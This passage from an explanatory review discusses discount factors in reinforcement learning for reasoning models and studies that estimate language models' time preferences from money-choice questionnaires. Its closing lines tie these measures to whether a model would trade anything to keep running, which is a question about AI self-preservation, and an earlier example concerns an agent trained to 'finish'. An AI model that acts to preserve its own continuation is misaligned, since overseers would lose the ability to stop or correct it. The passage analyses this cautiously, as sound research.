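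*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives each type of reward its own discount factor. In its experiments, a low factor worked well for a repetition penalty because it tied the penalty to the repeated tokens. But lowering the factor for correct answers made the model abandon approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies its discount only to the reasoning tokens and leaves the rewards for formatting undiscounted.

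Practitioners may discount only to stabilise learning, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that this generally works in deep reinforcement learning. But in the example with the finishing reward, a designer who wanted the highest long-run income and set γ to 0.95 for stability would train the agent to finish.

### Measuring models' time preferences

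Psychologists measure impatience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives language models a standard questionnaire with 27 such choices and estimates κ, the hyperbolic discounting parameter from an earlier section.

| Respondent | κ per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
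|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

By these estimates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 today to Claude and about $72 to the human controls. Asking the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user raised κ by a factor of about 1.6, while κ differed by a factor of about 2 between the two human groups.

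However, a single κ may not describe a model's choices well. A model that discounts in an orderly way should choose the later sum more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

The answers may also be imitations of human ones. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) gives an example in which a model said that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a switching point from research on how people discount. A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, but questionnaire answers cannot distinguish imitation from preference either. Choosing between hypothetical sums of money also differs from choosing whether to finish a task or carry on, so a low κ does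 not show that a model would give up anything to keep running.
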